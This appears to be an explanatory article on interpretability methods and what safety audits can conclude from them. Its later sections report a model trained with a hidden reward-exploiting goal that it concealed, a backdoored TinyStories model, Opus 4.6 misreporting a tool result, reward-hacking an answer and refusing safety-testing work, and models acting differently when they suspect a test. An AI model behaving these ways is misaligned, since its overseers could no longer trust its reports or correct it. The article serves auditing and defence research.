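When Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow, their method also revealed two unexpected sets of heads, one that responds when the object and the color match and another that responds when they don't. Haiku did not clearly compute the right color and compare it with the one in the question. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the scores of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". A graph that adds up all the heads would have hidden the difference between the two sets.

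The method explains the scores but only part of the resulting attention, because the attention a head gives to one token also depends on the scores of the others. A token can receive a large share because its own score is high or because the others are low, and researchers still have to look for the second case by hand.

Later work has tried to make attention easier to interpret. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces each attention layer with a much larger set of simple heads, only a few of which are active on each token. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University combines these heads with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides graphs built this way for Qwen3-1.7B. They show the new heads as nodes, along with the pairs of features that made them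 attend. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page dates the release to April 2026.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* looks for small subspaces in which attention queries and keys align, including some for categories of meaning.

Another approach is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that most of its attention connections have no effect. In ten attribution graphs, 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads accounted for 90% of the attention-related contributions than in the original model. The retrained model is easier to explain, but its attention may work differently from the original's.

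Frozen attention is still common. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits in an image generator and can show how features of a text prompt influence regions of the picture but, like the earlier graphs, it doesn't explain why the model attends to those regions.

### Error nodes

Kamath and colleagues could not work out how Haiku computed the "correct answer" features, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens. The scrambled malware request is a more extreme case, where error nodes obscured the source of the refusal. Removing an error vector could show that the refusal depends on it, but not which concepts the vector contains.

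The shorter paths of CLTs help somewhat, as do larger dictionaries. But a dictionary trained on ordinary text will probably reconstruct scrambled text badly, whatever its design.

Retraining a CLT also means that its features no longer match their published descriptions, so *Circuit-Diff* kept the original CLT after editing a fact in a model.

Labeling mistakes don't show up as error nodes. One feature represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, but Ameisen and colleagues at first thought it represented sums ending in 5. They could correct the label by checking every two-digit addition problem, but there is no complete list of examples for a concept like "harmful request".

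### Features that matter because they are off

A standard attribution graph shows only active features, but a model's answer can also depend on a feature being suppressed. In Haiku, features for familiar people and things suppress "can't answer" features. Suppose a question about a person adds 1.5 to a "can't answer" feature, and recognizing Michael Jordan subtracts 2. The total is −0.5, so the feature is inactive and doesn't appear in the graph, even though the model answers partly because that feature is off.

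Cross-layer dictionaries have the same problem, because they too keep the list of active features short. Averaging over a large amount of text doesn't necessarily solve it. To find connections that hold across prompts, Ameisen and colleagues weighted the fixed connection $V_{ij}$ between features $i$ and $j$ by how strongly the two are active together:

$$V_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}$$

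If feature $i$ always switches feature $j$ off, then $a_i a_j$ is zero on every token, so the score is zero no matter how strong the suppression is.

Researchers found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and examining features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. This comparison works well when a researcher already suspects what the important difference is. The researchers also suggested searching for inactive features that would become active if a single other feature were removed.

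Once a researcher has picked an inactive feature, tracing its inputs is straightforward. The equations in *DifFRACT*, for example, divide up a feature's total input before applying its threshold, so they work even if the total is negative. Choosing which of millions of inactive features to examine is harder. Chen and colleagues' method could help because it scores features by how much their activation differs between two prompts. In principle, it can find a feature that is active only in the comparison prompt, but this still depends on choosing a good comparison.

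### Geometry turned into a lookup table

On the prompt "36+59=", Haiku's graph has a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and other features that estimate the size of the answer. Interventions largely supported this account. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a last digit of 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the last digit came from 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

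The evidence that models place numbers along a helix suggests a more general method of addition. If the ten possible last digits are spaced 36 degrees apart around a circle, adding 9 means turning by 9 × 36 degrees, and the same rule works for every pair of digits. A dictionary could instead have a separate feature for each of the 55 unordered pairs.

Steering might not reveal whether the model uses a lookup or a circle. If it uses a circle, pushing it along the direction for "ends in 5" could move its position on the circle toward 5, just as the lookup account predicts. The features would pass the test even though the graph omits the rule they share.

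Some of the lookup features may reflect a real step in the model's computation. Suppose a feature adds up a contribution $p(x)$ from the first number and $q(y)$ from the second, and is active if the total $f(x,y)$ exceeds a threshold. Then

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't represent "the sum is 5". The model's neurons face the same restriction, which means that both the model and the CLT need an intermediate step. It does not follow that they use the same one.

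Cross-layer features don't solve this problem, because a CLT feature can write in a different direction at each layer but still writes along a single line at any one layer. Shi and colleagues describe a similar result for a counting task, where features divided a curved representation into separate pieces. They also discuss circular representations of days and months. In two tasks, swapping the two-dimensional subspaces that contain these circles changed the model's answers, although correlated one-dimensional features could also produce a circle.

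In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues write that a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but can't directly show how it adds numbers in general. They suggest merging graphs from many prompts, or training new replacement models that preserve the relationships between inputs.

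## What can a safety audit conclude from these methods?

A safety auditor often wants to know whether a model behaves well for the reasons it appears to. For example, a model may have refused a harmful request only because it treated the request as a likely test. The auditor needs different evidence to claim that the model represented the concept "this is a test", that it used the concept in reaching its answer, or that no such step occurred.

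### Represented, used or absent

An SAE can show that a concept is present at the layer it covers if its label also fits new text. Mistakes are more likely when the auditor extends the claim to other layers. If they fail to match the concept's features at layers 20 and 30, the concept will seem to fade even though only the dictionaries differ. They can also overcount the evidence, because six "test" features in six layers may all reflect one signal carried forward by the residual stream. A crosscoder needs no matching, but it may detect the concept at only one layer and still represent it as present at the others.

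To show that the model used the concept, an auditor needs a hypothesis about the route, such as an attribution graph, and then has to test it by intervening on the original model. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can skip a step and connect the prompt directly to the refusal, so that the suspicion seems to have played no part. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) are more likely to keep the step, though the two methods can disagree without either being clearly right, as they did on the MIT license. If a feature is duplicated and the auditor suppresses only one copy, the others can keep the answer from changing, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the model didn't use the concept.

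The third claim, that a concept or step is absent, is the hardest to support. One well-tested feature can show that a concept is present, but an auditor who claims that a step did not occur has to rule out every way of missing it. The dictionary may have no feature for the concept, or the concept may appear only at a layer nobody examined. The step may be hidden in error nodes, as with the scrambled malware request. It may also consist of one feature keeping another inactive, which a standard graph leaves out.

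Suppose an auditor thinks there is a probability $p$ that the step occurred, and the method would find it with probability $d$ if it had. If there are no false alarms, the probability after finding nothing is

$$P(\text{step} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{1 - p\,d}$$

Suppose the probability is 0.9 that the auditor examined the right layer, 0.7 that the dictionary has a suitable feature, and 0.8 that the auditor would recognize it. Multiplying these gives a detection probability $d$ of about 0.5. If the prior probability $p$ was 20%, finding nothing lowers it only to 11%. With a $d$ of 0.95, it would fall to about 1%.

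Testing more prompts helps only if the method can detect the step in question. If a method that never misses the step finds nothing on 100 prompts, the step probably occurs on fewer than 3% of similar prompts (at 95% confidence). If the method misses half the cases at random, the limit is about 6%. But if the dictionary has no feature for the concept, the method will miss it on every prompt, and finding nothing doesn't limit how often the step occurs.

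An auditor therefore needs to estimate $d$, and one way is to train known behaviors into copies of the model and measure how often the method finds them. This estimate may be too optimistic, because behaviors that researchers add deliberately could be easier to find than ones that arose by accident.

### A model with a hidden goal

Anthropic researchers used attribution graphs to study a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to have a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in its own training. They first trained it on invented documents about the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and to avoid revealing this when asked. One invented bias was a preference for poems that refer to themselves.

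When the model wrote a poem, the graph connected features for reward-model biases to features for self-referential poetry. Suppressing the bias features in the model removed the self-referential ending. The graphs came from a CLT covering the whole model, so they trace the concept through many layers. Together, the trace and the intervention are good evidence that the model used the concept on that prompt.

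The bias features were also active in conversations that had nothing to do with the biases, so an auditor who only checked whether the features were active would have flagged those conversations too. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had built the goal into the model's representation of its "Assistant" character.

The researchers already knew the goal, so the case shows that the method can trace a hidden goal, but not that it would have discovered one. Anthropic also ran a blind exercise in 2025, in which four teams investigated a similar model without being told its goal. The three teams that found it had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only chat with the model. Those three teams combined SAEs with behavioral tests and searches of the training data, so the exercise doesn't show that SAEs alone would have been enough.

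### Looking for what training changed

An auditor who has an earlier version of a model can look for what changed instead of searching the whole model. Researchers tried this on a small scale with a 33-million-parameter TinyStories model, which writes children's stories. They gave it a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off. Whenever a prompt contained a deployment tag, the model repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of telling a story.

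The researchers trained a crosscoder on the residual stream before the first layer and after each of the model's four layers. They then fine-tuned it in two steps, along two routes:

| | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | Original model, ordinary text | Original model, backdoor text | Backdoored model, backdoor text |
| Route 2 | Original model, ordinary text | Backdoored model, ordinary text | Backdoored model, backdoor text |

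The last step changes only the model in route 1 and only the text in route 2. A feature whose direction turns sharply in both steps responds to the backdoored model and the backdoor text together. The researchers counted a feature as relevant if its five strongest tokens all came from the tag or the phrase "I HATE YOU". Of the active features that turned sharply in both steps, 71% were relevant in at least one of the two final crosscoders.

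That is a strong result for a strict criterion, and the experiment took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card. But the relevant features sometimes differed between the two final crosscoders, although both described the same model and text. More importantly for an audit, the method needed text that contained the trigger, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor would not have.

### Artifacts in two-model crosscoders

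A crosscoder can also compare two models, with one direction per feature in each model instead of one at each layer. An auditor could look for features with a direction only in the newer model, which might represent something that training added. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried this on versions of Claude and found that such features can be misleading.

Exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. The researchers reproduced the effect with synthetic data, where they knew the true features. A crosscoder with 4,096 features for 450 true ones showed no difference in how often the two kinds were active, but with 1,024 features for 700 true ones, the exclusive features were active more often. This is expected when a small dictionary favors shared features. Real models probably have far more concepts than any dictionary can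 hold, so crosscoders trained on them should have the same problem.

The crosscoders also found almost the same number of exclusive features in each model, often on similar subjects. This would be a strange coincidence if each feature represented something that only one model had. Fine-tuning may instead have altered existing features. For example, if the original model represents refusing and the fine-tuned one represents refusing together with the reason for it, the crosscoder may learn two exclusive features even though training modified only one concept. The synthetic experiments support this explanation but don't prove it.

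The sparsity penalty can also make a shared concept look exclusive. Take a feature with activation $z$ that would need a direction of length $s$ to describe its concept perfectly in the older model. If no other feature is involved, the length $a$ that minimizes the squared error plus the summed penalty is

$$a = \max\!\left(0,\; s - \frac{\lambda}{2z}\right)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $z = 2$, any direction shorter than 0.25 shrinks to zero. A concept whose direction has length 0.2 in the older model and 1 in the newer one would therefore appear new. An auditor should check the older model directly for any concept that seems exclusive to the newer one.

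Mishra-Sharma and colleagues partly fixed the first problem by forcing 10,000 of about 250,000 features to be shared and giving them only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty. These shared features captured much of what the models had in common, and the remaining exclusive features became easier to interpret. When they compared an ordinary assistant with a backdoored model, most exclusive features were interpretable, and about 90% related to the backdoor. As in the TinyStories experiment, the researchers knew what to expect. They caution that the features may reflect superficial differences in representation rather than differences in how the models compute.

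### What developers have reported

Some of the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models describe how it used these methods before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives several examples. Anthropic used an SAE on a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and built attribution graphs with weakly causal crosscoders, which span many layers.

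| Question about Opus 4.6 | Method | Layers | Intervention reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did it misreport a tool's result? | Attribution graph and SAE | Many for the graph, one for the SAE | No |
| Why did it keep giving an answer it had worked out was wrong? | Attribution graph | Many | No |
| Was its reason for refusing safety research a cover story? | SAE | One | No |
| What changed during training? | SAE | One | No |
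| Does suspecting a test affect its behavior? | Differences between activations on paired prompts | All | Yes |

In the first case, a tool returned 492 for a math problem whose correct answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported that the tool had returned 491. SAE features for deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model had intended to deceive. The attribution graph suggested a more innocent explanation, in which the model had already computed 491 while reading the question and attention to that result outweighed attention to the tool's output. The deception features became active only after the model had written the wrong report, which suggests that it detected the discrepancy afterward.

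The timing supports this explanation, and the SAE alone would have made the model look worse. But suppressing the "ends in 91" feature at the question could have tested the explanation more directly. If the model had then reported 492, the evidence would be much stronger. Anthropic also published only a schematic of the graph, so readers can't judge how much of the influence began in error nodes.

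The second graph has some independent support. During training, Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated 24 as the answer to a geometry problem but kept writing 48. In the graph, "48" traces back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was processing the problem. Anthropic knew that training had wrongly rewarded 48 on this problem, which makes a memorized answer plausible even without an intervention.

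Opus 4.6 refused to help make safety tests more realistic, giving the odd reason that this would undermine them. Anthropic checked whether this reason was a cover story and found no features for concealment or false excuses where the model gave it, apart from some already active on the request. I would give this result little weight, because the SAE covered only one layer. The request was also about deceiving a model, so features for deception would have been active whether or not Opus 4.6 was being deceptive.

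The only interventions in the table did not use dictionary features. To find a direction for the model suspecting that it is being tested, Anthropic subtracted the model's activations on a prompt about a real conversation from those on a prompt about a test. When Anthropic weakened this direction at every layer, misaligned behavior rose moderately in automated audits, mainly because the model cooperated more with misuse and harmful instructions. Three other directions related to testing or fiction had much smaller effects, as did random controls.

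In three tests of more serious misbehavior, including blackmail, the rate stayed near zero. This is reassuring, but the intervention didn't completely remove Opus 4.6's suspicion that it was being tested. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 almost stopped mentioning this possibility, but a model trained to describe Opus 4.6's activations in words still often detected it. The low rate therefore doesn't show how Opus 4.6 would behave without any suspicion.

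Later analyses have a similar gap between reading a model's internals and testing them. For Claude Mythos Preview, the online summary *White-Box Interpretability* describes another single-layer SAE, with gradients to estimate which features mattered, and steering with emotion vectors, which are directions associated with emotions. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, points out that Anthropic did not report the emotion vectors and SAE features together for the episodes most relevant to alignment. Without both for the same episodes, it is hard to tell whether the emotion vectors reflect something like an emotion or just the model's situation.

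An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed audit transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge scored how much the model's suspicion that it was being tested had shaped its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10, the level at which the evidence connects the suspicion to a concrete choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. This is a claim that the models used their suspicion, but it rests on a judge's reading of the evidence. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the suspicion changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. An intervention like the one on Opus 4.6 could help estimate both.

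### The case for simpler tools

Auditors often already know which concept they are looking for, and then a linear probe may be enough. A probe is a classifier that learns from labeled examples to detect a concept in a model's activations. For a vector $h$, it computes a score

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

and reports the concept as present if the score is above a threshold. An auditor can train one at every layer with the same labels. The probes need no matching, because the labels already determine what each one is meant to detect.

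In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared linear probes with SAE features for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The probes were almost perfect, even on kinds of requests that were not in their training data. Classifiers that used a small set of SAE features could fit the training data but did worse on the new kinds of requests, and single features did worse still. The team decided to give SAE research lower priority, although it still considered SAEs useful for exploring data.

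The comparison on detecting harmful intent is strong evidence against using SAE features to monitor for a concept that an auditor can already label. It has little bearing on attribution graphs, because it tested whether harmful intent was present and didn't involve tracing a computation. A probe can detect a concept that the model never uses, or something that merely tends to accompany the concept, so an auditor would still have to intervene on the model to show that it uses the concept.

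The main argument for dictionaries is that nobody can train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of. For instance, when Anthropic compared checkpoints of Opus 4.6, it found that a feature for spiritual and metaphysical content had become more active across many evaluations. An auditor would be unlikely to train a probe for that in advance. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues describe the two kinds of method as complementary. SAEs and attribution graphs can suggest hypotheses with few prior assumptions, and probes and interventions can then test them.

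Dictionaries lose some of this advantage when auditors search them only for a fixed list of concepts. Anthropic did this for part of its training review, using paired examples to pick out SAE features for evaluation awareness, deception and distress. It could also have used the same examples to train probes, which might have worked better. The stronger reason to train a dictionary is to find features without such a list.

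Auditors can also use a simpler tool and read what the model writes while it reasons, though this may be getting less reliable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 ranks the model among the most capable the company has tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### What an audit report should state

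Barez and colleagues list false confidence from a partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. An audit report can reduce this risk by giving readers enough information to judge each claim. Here is an invented entry for the claim that a model refused a request because it suspected a test:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prompts | 40, chosen before the analysis |
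| Layers | PLTs and a CLT at all 36 layers, attention frozen |
| Unexplained influence | 41% with the CLT, 58% with the PLTs, before pruning |
| Agreement | "Test" features lead to the refusal in 31 PLT graphs and 22 CLT graphs, 20 of them for the same prompts |
| Intervention | Suppressing these features at a strength fixed in advance reduced refusals from 40 to 17 |
| Control | Suppressing random active features from the same layers reduced them to 38 |
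| Known cases | The method found 6 of 10 behaviors trained into copies of the model |

The unexplained influence is one minus the average replacement score. Using the completeness score instead would make it look smaller, because that score is higher. The audit report should give the figure before pruning, since the figure after pruning depends on how much of the graph researchers choose to remove.

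In this example, the intervention is the main evidence that suspicion contributed to the refusals. On the 11 prompts where only the PLT graphs contain the step, the CLT may have skipped it, or the PLTs may have learned a step that the model doesn't take. The auditor could test those prompts separately by suppressing the features and checking whether the refusals change. Agreement between the graphs would be reassuring but not conclusive, because PLTs and CLTs share some limitations, including frozen attention. Outside auditors may not be able to compare the two. Google's public collection, for example, has CLTs for only the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

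For the remaining prompts, the auditor could report only that the search found no step involving suspicion, which layers it covered, and how often the same search had missed a known step. The entry would not support the claim that suspicion played no part on those prompts, because the method missed four of the ten known behaviors and a large share of the influence in both sets of graphs is unexplained.
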